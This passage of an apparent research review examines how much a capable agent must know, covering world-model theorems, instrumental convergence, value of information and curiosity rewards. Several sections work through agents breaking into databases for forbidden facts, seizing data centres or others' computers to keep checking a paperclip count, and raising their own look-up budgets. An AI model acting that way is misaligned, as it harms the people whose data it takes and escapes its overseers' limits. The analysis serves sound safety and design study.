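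Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes the requirement that the agent do reasonably well on every goal. His theorem needs only a low average failure rate, $\bar\delta$, across the tested goals. With $N$ trials, one version of his bound on the average error is about

$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt N}+1.5\,\bar\delta,$$

plus a term that shrinks as $1/N$. If the average failure rate is 4%, the second part remains at 0.06 however many trials the goals involve. An agent can therefore be quite wrong about a few transitions and still do well on average. Nayebi also proves that an agent which sees only part of its environment must remember whatever distinctions the tested goals depend on, but he stresses that no such theorem can force it to learn distinctions that no goal tests.

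### One deep goal needs less than many

All these theorems depend on the range of goals. A single goal requires much less knowledge, even if it is very deep. For example, an agent's only task might be to bet on whether the hatch will open more than 1,250 times, and then pull the lever 2,500 times. It needs to know only whether $P$ is above or below one half. If $P$ is 0.9, a few pulls will make the agent almost certain that it is above one half, and the difference between 0.90 and 0.91 will never matter. The researcher needs goals with many different values of $k$ to extract a precise probability, and an agent has to know that probability only if it must be ready for all of those goals.

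Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is competent across all goals. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any level below 1, its failure rate will exceed that level on some sufficiently deep goal. Small weaknesses can add up over many steps. An agent that is 5% less likely than the best one to complete each step is only 36% as likely to complete 20 steps in a row, and 0.6% as likely to complete 100. This makes the most dramatic reading of the original theorem doubtful, because only an optimal agent of this kind can maintain a fixed failure rate at unlimited depth.

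They propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. On a transition where the agent passes their test, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P),$$

where $n$ is the number of trials. With 100 trials, a failure rate of 0.01 and $P=0.5$, this is about 0.008. The test requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, so it is useful for auditing an agent but cannot reveal an unknown environment.

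In a maze with 625 states, Lu, Wu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When its task was to write on the paper, it often got stuck in loops. The result was fairly predictable because the researchers chose the locations to match what the agent already knew, but it shows that an agent can complete a task with many steps even when its model of the rest of the maze is poor.

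### How the necessary model grows with the tasks

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to calculate how much of the environment a set of tasks requires an agent to model. When an agent plans, it uses its model to calculate

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,v(s')\big],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor, $s'$ the next state and $v(s')$ the value of being there. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same answer in every state, for every policy and every value function that the agent will use. They may still make very different predictions about what will happen.

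For example, suppose an action takes a robot to room A or room C with equal probability. For its current task, A is worth 0, B is worth 5 and C is worth 10. A model that predicts room B every time gives the correct average value of 5, so the robot can plan with it and lose nothing. If the robot is then given a second task, for which B is worth 10 and the other rooms are worth 0, the same model predicts a value of 10 when the true value is 0. The robot therefore has to learn more about where the action leads.

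Grimm and colleagues prove that each addition to the set of policies or value functions can only shrink the set of adequate models. If there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, and the agent uses $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent value functions, the number of ways in which an adequate model can still differ from the truth is at most

$$S\,(SA-mk).$$

An environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size Richens and colleagues used, has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. If the policies cover all five actions, the limit falls to 1,800 with two value functions, 1,000 with ten, and zero with twenty, at which point only the true model is adequate.

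The number of value functions can exceed the number of tasks, because an agent may compare several policies for one task, and each policy has its own value function. But the model stops needing to grow once it is correct for twenty independent value functions, because any other value function must be a weighted sum of those. It can stop much earlier if new tasks resemble old ones. In a finite and unchanging environment, a wider range of goals can therefore require the agent to learn a complete model of it, but no more. If the number of states is unlimited, the necessary model could keep growing with the tasks.

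An agent with a narrower range of tasks can benefit from ignoring parts of the environment that are irrelevant to them. *The Value Equivalence Principle* shows that an agent with limited capacity may fail to find an adequate model if it tries to predict every transition as accurately as possible. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), models built for the task can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, likewise says that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

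Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. Suppose a factory machine's temperature and its warning light always change together. An agent can predict both, and pursue any goal in the factory as it stands, without knowing whether the heat turns on the light. But if someone may rewire the machine, the agent needs to know which affects the other.

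### From having knowledge to seeking it

The theorems describe what a competent agent must have learned, but not how. Its designer may have supplied the knowledge during training, or the agent may have learned by watching someone else act. Richens and colleagues also point out that their proof shows that a world model can be recovered from the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. A competent agent could therefore have an excellent model of its environment and no reason to gather more information.

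An agent that starts without this knowledge and can learn only by pulling the lever needs 25 pulls to estimate $P=0.5$ with a typical error of 0.1, and 2,500 pulls for a typical error of 0.01. The goals that guarantee those errors involve the same numbers of pulls, so for moderate competence, the experience an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the depth of its goals. But to choose correctly at almost every value of $k$, it needs an error of about $1/N$, which takes about $N^2/4$ pulls, or 1.6 million when the goals involve 2,500 pulls.

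A task-relative agent would usually stop long before that. With 2,500 pulls and $P=0.5$, the wrong choice at $k=1{,}250$ lowers the chance of success only from 50.8% to 49.2%. Unless the reward for success is very large or the agent faces such choices very often, another million pulls aren't worth the time. The theorem gives how much an agent must know to reach a chosen level of competence, and the value of information determines whether that level is worth reaching.

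An agent with broad goals has reason to explore in advance when it lacks the knowledge it needs, must be ready before it learns which goal it will get, and would lose more by being unprepared than by investigating. For example, a repair robot might get one job a day, chosen at random from a hundred kinds, each of which depends on a fact the robot doesn't know. It loses 1 point whenever it looks up a fact. If it starts a job without the fact it needs, it loses 10 points but learns the fact.

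If the robot has time to look up a fact after a job arrives, it should wait, because it may never need most of the facts. Otherwise, it must decide what to learn before it starts work. Over $T$ days, the chance that it will need any particular fact is $1-0.99^T$, so learning that fact in advance saves it $10(1-0.99^T)$ on average. This is 0.96 for ten days and 1.05 for eleven. A robot with ten days of work should therefore look up nothing in advance, and one with eleven days should look up all hundred facts, though on average it will use only about ten of them.

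Even the second robot stops learning after a hundred facts, and it would stop earlier if its designer told it which jobs to expect. Richens and colleagues expect that in domains too complex to model in advance, agents will have to do some of their learning during the task. An agent can then at least focus its learning on the goal it has been given.

A wider range of goals can also raise the penalty needed to deter an agent from breaking rules to get information. Breaking into a locked database with all hundred facts would save the second robot 100 units of study, so a penalty of 200 would deter it. A robot with a thousand kinds of job and a long enough working life would save 1,000 units, so the same penalty would no longer be enough.

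## Goals about the world: is almost any knowledge useful?

The repair robot's designer could list the hundred facts its jobs depended on, but nobody can write such a list for an agent that has to keep a company profitable or reduce road deaths in a city, because so many facts might matter. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, capable agents would want much the same knowledge almost regardless of their goals.

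### Why different goals might call for the same knowledge

Researchers call the general argument instrumental convergence. Some things, such as money, computing power and staying in operation, help with nearly any goal, so agents with very different goals have reason to seek them. Omohundro (2008) applied the idea to self-improvement and concluded that attempts to prevent it would probably fail because intelligent systems would find a way around them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used a chess robot to explain why such systems would seek to improve. If the robot finds a more efficient algorithm, or a way to learn faster, it plays better for the rest of its existence. A botched change could do equally lasting damage, so the robot would have reason to understand itself in detail first. As with the casino's unknown arm, though, a long life makes each such discovery more valuable, but we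 can't infer from it how many discoveries there are to make.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis and included cognitive enhancement in his list of convergent aims. He expects agents to value many kinds of information as a means to their ends, but he names several exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Acquiring, storing and processing information takes resources, which may be worth more than the information. Some agents may want to remain ignorant of certain facts, or may strike better bargains if others know that they are ignorant. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

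At the other extreme, he considers an agent with nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. It would place a very high value on becoming more intelligent, because doing so might let it shape the whole future. The thesis therefore allows for agents that have no further use for intelligence and agents that always want more, depending on their goals and situation.

### What follows when nobody knows the goal

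Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a version of the claim that almost any knowledge is useful. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose preferences over final outcomes are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. By the reasoning behind Good's theorem, free information never narrows the range of results this agent can bring about. The agent is therefore at least as likely to accept the information as to refuse it, and more likely to accept it if it widens that range. Tarsney concedes that information is almost never free, but considers the result a useful idealisation.

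Predicting which information the agent will want is much harder. One of Tarsney's proofs translates into a choice between two manuals. Suppose ten outcomes are possible and the agent has time to read one manual. The first explains how to prevent any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. The second explains how to raise any one outcome's probability to 25%, which leaves each of the others at about 8%.

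An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the other nine should read the first manual, because it will then always get an outcome it likes, compared with 92% of the time after reading the second. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should read the second, because it will then succeed 25% of the time, compared with 11% after reading the first. Both agents want knowledge, but an observer who doesn't know their goals can't tell which manual either will choose. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may predict little in cases like this. He expects it to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal.

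Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical. He distinguishes what is valuable for an agent to have from what is rational for it to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, it would be irrational for an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible to enhance its cognition first, because that would delay the milk. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic doubt about whether existing accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal can support the argument.

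Gallow also starts from random desires, but he lets the agent care about what it does as well as what happens in the end, so it might dislike studying. Random desires are then equally likely to favour either of any two complete plans. He finds that such agents tend to leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more choices open, but he finds no tendency toward cognitive enhancement. If anything, he suspects they tend to avoid it, because an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is more intelligent, so enhancing itself leaves more to chance.

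Even on Gallow's assumptions, though, free information has an advantage because it lets the agent choose differently after each possible result. Suppose an agent can look up a yes-or-no fact before picking one of two actions, and both answers are equally likely. If the values it attaches to each combination of looking or not looking, answer, and action are independent and normally distributed, it prefers to look about 58% of the time. With ten possible answers and ten actions, this rises to more than 99.9%.

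The second figure is so high because, with goals drawn this way, every fact changes the value of every action. Designers seldom give agents goals like that. A parcel-sorting agent, for example, earns the same reward whether or not it is raining. A designer has to examine how a known task works to find out which facts matter to the agent.

### Tracing a fact to the payoff

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a test for this using a causal influence diagram, in which each variable is a point and arrows run from causes to effects. One point is the agent's decision $D$, and one or more others are payoffs. An arrow from a variable into $D$ means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

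The test applies to any fact $X$ that the decision doesn't influence. Draw an arrow from $X$ to the decision, so that the agent knows $X$ when it chooses. The fact has no value if

$$X\perp \mathbf{U}^D\mid \mathbf{Pa}^D\cup\{D\}\setminus\{X\}.$$

Here $\mathbf{U}^D$ is the payoffs that the decision can affect, and $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ is everything the agent observes. The symbol $\perp$ means that, given the decision and the agent's other observations, the diagram has no open path through which $X$ could carry information about those payoffs.

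Most paths are open until the agent observes something on them. Suppose rain makes the road wet and a wet road causes accidents. An agent that already knows the road is wet learns nothing more about accidents along that path from hearing that it rained. Observing a common cause also closes the path between its effects. But the path between two causes of a common effect is closed until the agent observes that effect or one of its consequences.

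Everitt and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, a student's race influences which high school the student attends, the school influences the quality of the student's education, and that quality influences the grade. Gender affects none of these. If the predictor is given the high school, adding race or gender doesn't improve its predictions. If the university withholds the high school, race can become valuable as evidence about the school. Withholding a fact from an agent can therefore make substitutes for it more valuable.

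A fact that fails the test has no value, whatever the probabilities and payoffs are. Everitt and colleagues prove that any fact which passes has value for at least one set of probabilities and payoffs that fits the diagram. The test does not measure how large that value is.

In one narrow task, an agent sends each parcel down one of several chutes and earns 1 if the parcel reaches the right van. The parcel's destination determines the code on its label, and the scanner's reading depends on that code and on any smudges on the label. Two arrows lead to the payoff, one from the destination and one from the chosen chute.

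If the agent sees only the scanner's reading, it would benefit from knowing the destination. It might also benefit from knowing whether the label is smudged, because the reading depends on both the code and any smudge, and a smudge is a reason to trust the reading less. The weather and the sender's income have no path to the payoff. Learning the destination then closes every remaining path, so no other fact can help the agent sort that parcel.

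Suppose the agent's task is to keep a bakery profitable for ten years. The agent's decision is a complete business plan, which the test can treat as a single choice. The diagram has a payoff for each year's profit, with arrows to those payoffs from flour prices, wages, taxes, customers' tastes and rivals' prices. Further back, weather and wars affect flour prices, elections affect taxes, and a rival's debts affect how far it can cut its prices.

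The weather, which was worthless to the parcel sorter, now has a path to the payoff. So do the rival's private accounts and, if a replacement would run the bakery differently, the owner's thoughts about replacing the agent. The test doesn't distinguish facts the agent is allowed to look up from facts it isn't, so a goal that depends on more of the world can give the agent a reason to want forbidden information as well as permitted information.

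A longer task also makes these paths harder to close. If the agent knew the price of flour in year eight, the harvest that determined it would no longer matter along that path. But nobody can observe that price today, so anything that helps forecast it could still be useful. The parcel sorter can close all its paths at once because the fact it needs is already printed on the label.

Learning one fact can also make another worth knowing. Suppose the bakery's online sales fall in March, either because a rival offered a discount or because the bakery's website is faulty. Before sales fell, knowing about the rival's discount would not have helped the agent judge whether the website was faulty. Now, finding that there was no discount would be strong evidence of a fault, so the agent has a new reason to find out about the rival. Each surprise in a long task can give the agent a reason to look for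 more information.

Even so, many facts are worthless to the agent. The number of Neptune's moons, for example, has no effect on the bakery's profits. Fixed sums that the agent can't influence may not matter either, although this depends on how the designer words the goal. Suppose a court is equally likely to fine the bakery 5 or nothing. A cautious plan earns 2 for certain, and a risky one has a 15% chance of earning 10 and otherwise earns nothing.

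An agent that maximises total profit prefers the cautious plan whatever the court decides, because the risky plan earns only 1.5 on average, so learning the ruling early is of no use to it. Suppose the designer instead rewards the agent with 1 if the bakery ends in profit and 0 if it doesn't. This agent should take the cautious plan if there is no fine and the risky plan if there is, since only the risky plan can then make a profit. Knowing the ruling raises its chance of success from 50% to 57.5%. With a yes-or-no goal like "keep this company profitable", anything that moves the company closer to or further from the threshold can affect what the agent should do.

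### Useful facts that aren't worth learning

In the bakery's diagram, then, a great many facts could have some value, which is close to what the instrumental convergence argument claims. That doesn't necessarily mean the agent should look them all up, because reading a report takes time and computing power, and Gallow notes that a longer list of options takes longer to think through.

Suppose the most valuable fact is worth \$1 million to the bakery over the ten years, the second is worth a quarter as much, the third a ninth, and the $k$th $1/k^2$ as much. Suppose also that these values add up, and that the agent spends \$100 worth of attention on each fact it learns. The hundredth fact is worth \$100, so the agent stops there. The supply of useful facts is endless, but all the facts it ignores are together worth just under \$10,000.

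The agent learns more facts before stopping when the task is longer or attention is cheaper. If the task lasts a hundred times as long and every fact becomes a hundred times as valuable, the agent learns a thousand facts instead of a hundred. Lowering the price of attention from \$100 to \$1 per fact has the same effect. The agent also learns more if the value of each successive fact falls more slowly. If the $k$th fact is worth $1/k$ of the first, the agent learns 10,000 facts at \$100 each and a million at \$1.

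These figures are for an agent that can tell in advance which facts are valuable. If it had to pick at random from the million most valuable facts in the first example, the average fact would be worth about \$1.64, so at \$100 each it would learn none of them. Much of the work in a broad task may therefore be finding out which questions are worth asking, and an agent that is good at this may look up more facts than one that isn't.

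Some people have suggested to Gallow that knowledge and other resources would cost a superintelligent agent so little that it would pursue them anyway. He replies that a cost is whatever an agent would rather avoid, so nobody can know that an agent's costs are low without knowing what it wants. A designer who sets the agent's reward can at least calculate how much of that reward the agent gives up by searching.

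### Checking that the job is done

Even an agent with a small, definite goal may never stop gathering information. Bostrom's example is an agent whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After it makes and counts them, it may still have miscounted, or its memory of counting may be false. It can never be certain, so another check always raises the probability of success a little. If the agent loses nothing by checking, it will always prefer another check to stopping, and it may acquire more and more equipment to check with.

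To put numbers on this, let success be worth 1, and suppose that after the first count there is a 1% chance that the agent has failed without noticing. Each check halves that chance, because the agent finds and corrects half of the remaining errors. The first check is worth 0.005, the second 0.0025, and the $n$th

$$\frac{0.01}{2^n}.$$

The agent should keep checking as long as this is more than the cost of a check.

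| Cost of each check | Number of checks | Remaining chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 3 | About 1 in 800 |
| One millionth | 13 | About 1 in 800,000 |
| One billionth | 23 | About 1 in 800 million |
| Nothing | No limit | Approaches zero |

Cutting the return an agent loses on each check by a factor of a thousand adds only ten checks, so almost any loss per check makes the agent stop quickly. An agent that loses nothing by checking always has a reason to check again, even though all its checks together are worth only 0.01. A guaranteed penalty above 0.01 would deter it from breaking any rule to check. Bostrom's agent faces no such penalty, because only paperclips count toward its return. It loses nothing by using up electricity or taking over other people's computers.

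The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent. If the agent keeps using the same counting machine, and there is one chance in a thousand that the machine is faulty, repeated counts can't remove that 0.001 of doubt. Using a different machine that halves the doubt is worth 0.0005, which is 500 times the one millionth that the agent gives up to run a check. An agent that has got all it can from one method therefore has reason to look for new ones, and it can move from recounting paperclips to studying its own sensors and memory.

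But a check that interferes with the world usually puts the agent's own goal at some risk. If handling the paperclips carries a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the result, that risk lowers the agent's expected score by one billionth, which is enough to stop it after 23 checks. More drastic measures carry more risk. After 13 checks, the agent could gain at most about one millionth by seizing a data centre to run more of them. If the chance of provoking someone to destroy the paperclips is greater than that, the agent does better to leave the data centre alone. This risk is a weaker safeguard if nobody can resist the agent.

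*Superintelligence 12*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, discusses how to request ten paperclips without having the agent use the whole universe to slightly improve its odds of success. One answer is to set a deadline. If only paperclips made by midnight count, nothing the agent does after midnight can affect the payoff, so by Everitt and colleagues' test no later check has any value. Gallow's milk errand has no such deadline. The phrase "as soon as possible" keeps the agent from wasting time on the way, but after delivering the milk it may go on confirming that it did, unless the designer adds a time limit.

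A designer could also accept some doubt. If any chance of failure below 0.001 counts as full success, the agent stops after four checks. Alternatively, the designer could reward the agent only when it declares the job finished. Each check then delays the reward by one step, which reduces its value by about $1-\gamma$ for an agent with discount factor $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.999999, the reduction is one millionth, so the agent makes 13 checks. Discounting does not make the agent stop checking if the reward arrives at the same time whether or not it continues.

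Even without these measures, a recurring task can give an agent something to lose by checking. An agent that has to make a million paperclips every year needs its machines for next year's batch, so time spent recounting the last one is lost to production. The bakery agent also always has something else to do. An agent is more likely to check endlessly when it has a single goal, has apparently achieved it, and gives up nothing by continuing to look.

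## Does the proposal remove open-ended curiosity or move it into the goal?

The agent that keeps recounting its paperclips has no reward for curiosity, yet it always has a reason to check again. The relocation claim generalises from cases like this and comes in two forms. In the strong form, an agent with a broad enough goal behaves just like one with a reward for learning, so a designer gains nothing by leaving that reward out. In the weak form, the agent may never stop searching, but the task still determines what it looks for and how much it will give up to find it.

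How much of this is true depends on the goal. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug, and its return depends only on whether the program passes its tests. Once it has found the faulty line and a change that works, nothing else about the program matters. Tajwar and colleagues wanted their language models to explore in this way.

An agent that has to keep a company profitable for ten years can use far more facts, as in the bakery example. But each fact is useful only if it helps with some decision, such as what to charge or whom to hire.

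If the goal is to learn as much biology as possible, learning any biological fact advances it, even if the fact never changes what the agent does. The rule that an agent should seek information only as far as it raises the return on its task then excludes nothing in biology, so the proposal has moved open-ended curiosity about biology entirely into the goal.

Some research systems already have goals like this. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoDiscovery, in which a language model rates its belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data. The resulting surprise is the reward that guides the search for further hypotheses. People supply the datasets, but the system chooses its own questions. An agent rewarded for every surprise may always have another experiment to run. A designer could make the goal finite by instead grading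 the agent on a fixed exam of, say, 1,000 questions, since it would be finished once it could answer them all.

### Curiosity as preparation for unknown tasks

The main argument for the strong form comes from psychology. Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, extend the account they gave in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, where they derived curiosity from the future usefulness of knowledge. In their model, situation $k$ comes up next with probability $p_k$, and the agent knows the right response with probability $c_k$. Its chance of responding correctly is therefore $\sum_k p_k c_k$. The agent can raise $c_k$ by studying the situation, and $\gamma_k$ measures how easy the situation is to learn. If $h_k$ is the amount of study so far and $c_k = 1-e^{-\gamma_k h_k}$, a little more study raises the agent's chance of success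 at the rate

$$\Omega_k=\gamma_k\,p_k\,(1-c_k).$$

Dubey and Griffiths identify $\Omega_k$ with curiosity about situation $k$. If all situations are equally likely and equally easy to learn, only the last factor varies, so the agent studies whatever it knows least about, as a novelty seeker would. The same is true if the agent has no idea which situations it will face.

If familiar situations are more likely to recur, the agent prefers those it partly understands. When $p_k$ is proportional to past exposure, curiosity peaks at a confidence of about 63%. In the paper's example, someone in San Francisco is more curious about the local weather than about the weather in Kakamega, Kenya, until she has to move there for a job.

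Two experiments support the model. In the first, people could reveal the answers to 40 trivia questions by waiting ten seconds for each. They then took a ten-question quiz that paid eight cents per correct answer. For 120 people, every question was equally likely to appear in the quiz, and they mostly revealed the answers they were least sure of. The other 133 learned that questions they felt confident about were more likely to appear, and they mostly revealed answers they were moderately sure of.

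In the second experiment, 209 people practised unlocking boxes with sequences of one, three or six key presses. They normally made the most guesses in the three-press game. When the six-press game had an 80% chance of being the one that paid a bonus, they made the most guesses in that game instead.

These results show that people adjust their searches to what they expect to need. They don't show that usefulness is the only source of curiosity, because Dubey and Griffiths count any information seeking as curiosity, whatever motivates it, and participants in both experiments could earn money for knowing the answers.

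The model also leaves out any penalty for studying, so it ranks subjects but doesn't determine when the agent should stop. Suppose the agent will face $T$ situations, drawn from $N$ equally likely kinds. It gains 1 for each correct response and loses 1 for each unit of study, and $\gamma_k$ is 1 throughout. If it does all its studying in advance, it should stop when its confidence reaches $1-N/T$. With 1,000 kinds of situation, it should stop at 90% if it will face 10,000 situations and at 99% if it will face 100,000.

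But if there are a million kinds and the agent still faces only 10,000 situations, the first unit of study is worth 0.01, and the agent studies nothing. A broader goal can make an agent less inclined to learn in advance, unless the amount at stake grows too. This agent would study subjects in the same order as a novelty seeker, but it would stop much earlier or never start.

Curiosity that evolved or developed because knowledge is useful can also persist when the knowledge is useless. Dubey and Griffiths discuss people who enjoy British detective shows, although knowing who committed a fictional murder will never help them. They call these shows "the donuts of curiosity", because they exploit a normally useful drive, as donuts exploit a taste for sugar and fat. Curiosity rewards can emerge from a search for whatever makes artificial agents successful. An agent might similarly acquire a habit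 of investigating during training and keep it in tasks where it no longer helps. Open-ended curiosity would then have moved into the agent's habits rather than its goal.

### Noise and useless facts

Amayuelas and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent is curious or only pursues its task by offering it several actions with similar task value. A curious agent should prefer the most informative action, and should lose this preference when the designer switches off its reward for learning. The task value has to include any later use of the information, or an agent that tries an unknown slot machine only to earn more later would count as curious. Four more specific tests apply the same idea.

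One test of curiosity is to place the agent in front of a screen that shows random static. An agent rewarded for prediction errors will keep watching, because it can never predict the next image. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. One solution is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead, so that it leaves once they stop improving. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), people also seem to be motivated more by how quickly their uncertainty falls than by the uncertainty itself. The test therefore reveals a flaw only in simpler forms of curiosity, such as a reward for prediction errors.

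A task-relative agent also ignores the static, but it may keep watching an unpredictable display if the outcomes matter to its task. The bakery agent should check the price of flour every morning, even if the price changes at random. An agent that earns rewards only for better predictions has no reason to keep checking.

A broad goal can give the task-relative agent a reason to study static in case it hides something useful. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the static hides a code worth 1,000 to the agent, and each hour of study would reveal such a code with a probability of one half. If an hour of study uses resources worth 1 to the agent, it gives up after three hours without finding a code. If the code would be worth 100,000, it gives up after nine hours. The agent rewarded for prediction errors would keep studying the static indefinitely.

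Another test offers the agent a fact that is easy to learn but makes no difference to its task, like the alarm in Viteri and colleagues' machine when nothing depends on it. The designer has to attach a small penalty to learning the fact, because without one a task-relative agent would be indifferent between learning it and ignoring it. Only the curious agent will then accept the penalty to learn the fact.

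A broad goal makes such facts rarer, so the strong form comes closest to being true here. An agent that has just taken over a company may have little idea which facts it will need, so it may investigate whatever is least familiar. But as it learns that flour prices affect profits and the history of baking doesn't, its search becomes less like the novelty seeker's. The two searches stay the same only if every fact within reach is worth the effort of learning it, as might be true for the agent with the biology goal.

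### Taking away the task or the time

If the designer withdraws the task, a task-relative agent has no reason to spend resources on information, however broad its goal was, but a curious agent keeps seeking it. In *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022) built an agent that never received any task reward. It moved around an 11-by-11 grid in which one location made it curious about another, randomly chosen square. Its curiosity ended when it reached that square.

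Over 5,000 steps, the agent took increasingly direct routes back to the location that made it curious, but developed little preference for the squares that satisfied its curiosity. It behaved like a reader, described in another paper by Ady and colleagues, who never buys the same book twice but keeps returning to the bookshop. Answering one question did not satiate the agent, because it had learned to look for new ones. The researchers had programmed in which location would make it curious and which squares would satisfy it, so the experiment illustrates a possible design rather than something the agent discovered by itself.

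The agent with the biology goal and one with a permanent reward for learning both learn as much as they can while the goal is in force, but only the second keeps learning after the designer removes the goal.

The designer has to remove the task from the return that the agent maximises, though. If the owner dismisses the bakery agent but its return still depends on the bakery's profits, information about the bakery is as valuable as before. An agent that expects another, unknown task tomorrow also has reason to study today, and an observer who saw only the gap between the two tasks could easily mistake this preparation for curiosity. Murphy notes that when there is little or no task reward, designers use curiosity rewards for a similar purpose, to make an agent learn things that are "generally useful".

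The last test is to shorten the horizon. The agent with the unknown arm explores if it has 14 steps left but not if it has 13, whereas a curiosity reward can justify exploring even on the last step because it arrives as soon as the agent learns something. This difference remains when the goal is broad, since an agent with one day left to run a company can't benefit from a year of market research. It disappears with the biology goal, because learning a fact on the last day still counts toward that goal.

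Trained agents don't always follow this pattern. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model to choose among three arms, rewarding it only with the arms' payoffs. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, it scored 0.70 when the arms stayed the same for 30 rounds on average and 0.04 when they changed every round. They conclude that exploration disappears when its results can't be reused. But their score measures reward, and even a very curious agent would score about 0 when the arms change every round, so the low score doesn't show that the model stopped exploring.

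Rentschler and Roberts then trained agents to value only the current round, which should have removed any reason to explore. The agents still varied their choices at first and settled down later, and they performed about as well as before. The researchers suspect that the model's estimates vary with its recent experience, much as in Thompson sampling, but they haven't established this. An agent may therefore keep exploring after its horizon shrinks without being curious or planning ahead. On a small grid where the agent had to find a route to a goal, however, the same change reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

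For a goal like running a company, the strong form of the relocation claim is false, because all four tests can still distinguish the two kinds of agent. The tests don't refute the weak form. The agent that tests an endless row of switches for reward never stops on its own, though it would stop if its designer withdrew the task or shortened its horizon enough.

### What a designer can still adjust

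Designers can also limit exploration in agents that have curiosity rewards. According to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a common method is to add the task and curiosity rewards, with a coefficient between 0 and 1 to balance them. *CDE* favours exploration early in training and gradually shifts toward exploitation. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a design that instead guarantees a minimum of exploration, by requiring the agent to collect at least a set amount of curiosity reward.

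Balancing curiosity against the task is difficult. If learning each new fact lowers the agent's task reward by 1 unit and the bonus for each fact never fades, the agent will learn nothing extra when the bonus is 0.99 but will keep learning forever when it is 1.01. Amayuelas and colleagues consider this an open problem for agents that act through language and software tools.

With a task-relative agent, a designer can instead adjust the horizon, the look-up budget, the scope of the task and the utility deducted for each look-up. These limits all reduce permitted searching but have very different effects on the agent's incentive to break rules. Suppose a task depends on 1,000 facts, learning each fact adds 10 to the agent's utility, and each permitted look-up subtracts 1. The agent could also break into a database and learn all the facts at once with no deduction.

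| Setting | Gain from permitted search | Gain from breaking in | Advantage of breaking in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further limits | 9,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Budget of 100 look-ups | 900 | 10,000 | 9,100 |
| Permitted look-ups cost 5 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Horizon one-twentieth as long | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Task depends on only 100 facts | 900 | 1,000 | 100 |

A shorter horizon or a narrower scope makes the break-in less attractive because the facts are worth less. A budget makes it about nine times more attractive because the agent has no permitted way to learn the other 900 facts. Raising the penalty for permitted look-ups also makes the break-in more attractive, but by less. The designer could avoid this by applying the budget and the penalty to everything the agent learns, but would then have to detect what it learns illicitly. The agent with a budget of 100 look-ups would also gain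 8,100 if the budget rose to 1,000, so it has reason to ask for a larger budget, or to change the setting itself if it can.

Suppose the break-in does 6,000 worth of harm to the people whose data the agent reads. If the agent's return includes all of that harm, the agent breaks in only when its budget is 100 look-ups. If the return leaves out the harm, breaking in increases the return in every row of the table, even for the task that depends on only 100 facts.

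The people who choose these settings often have little reason to count the harm. A developer shapes the agent's habits and effective horizon in training, and the company that deploys it chooses the task and the budget. Both benefit when the agent succeeds, while the people whose data it reads usually control none of the settings. A law could impose a fine of 6,000, but if the agent has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, its expected loss is 600, which would deter it only with the shorter horizon or the narrower task.

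## Experiments that vary how long an agent lives

In theory, shortening a task-relative agent's horizon reduces its exploration. But trained agents only approximate the theory, and they may have habits that don't depend on how much time is left. Researchers have tested this by giving people and artificial agents more or less time to use what they learn. Most of the experiments below date from before 2025, and all use small tasks.

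### People with one choice left or six

Someone who keeps choosing the option that looks best also learns the most about it, which makes it hard to tell whether they chose it for the reward or the information. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, designed a task that separates these motives. Thirty-one students played 320 short games, each with two slot machines that paid between 1 and 100 points. Each machine's average payout stayed the same throughout a game, but individual payouts had a standard deviation of 8 points.

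The researchers dictated the first four choices of every game. In some games the student had to play one machine three times and the other once, and in the rest the student had to play each machine twice. The student then had either one free choice or six, and knew from the start how many.

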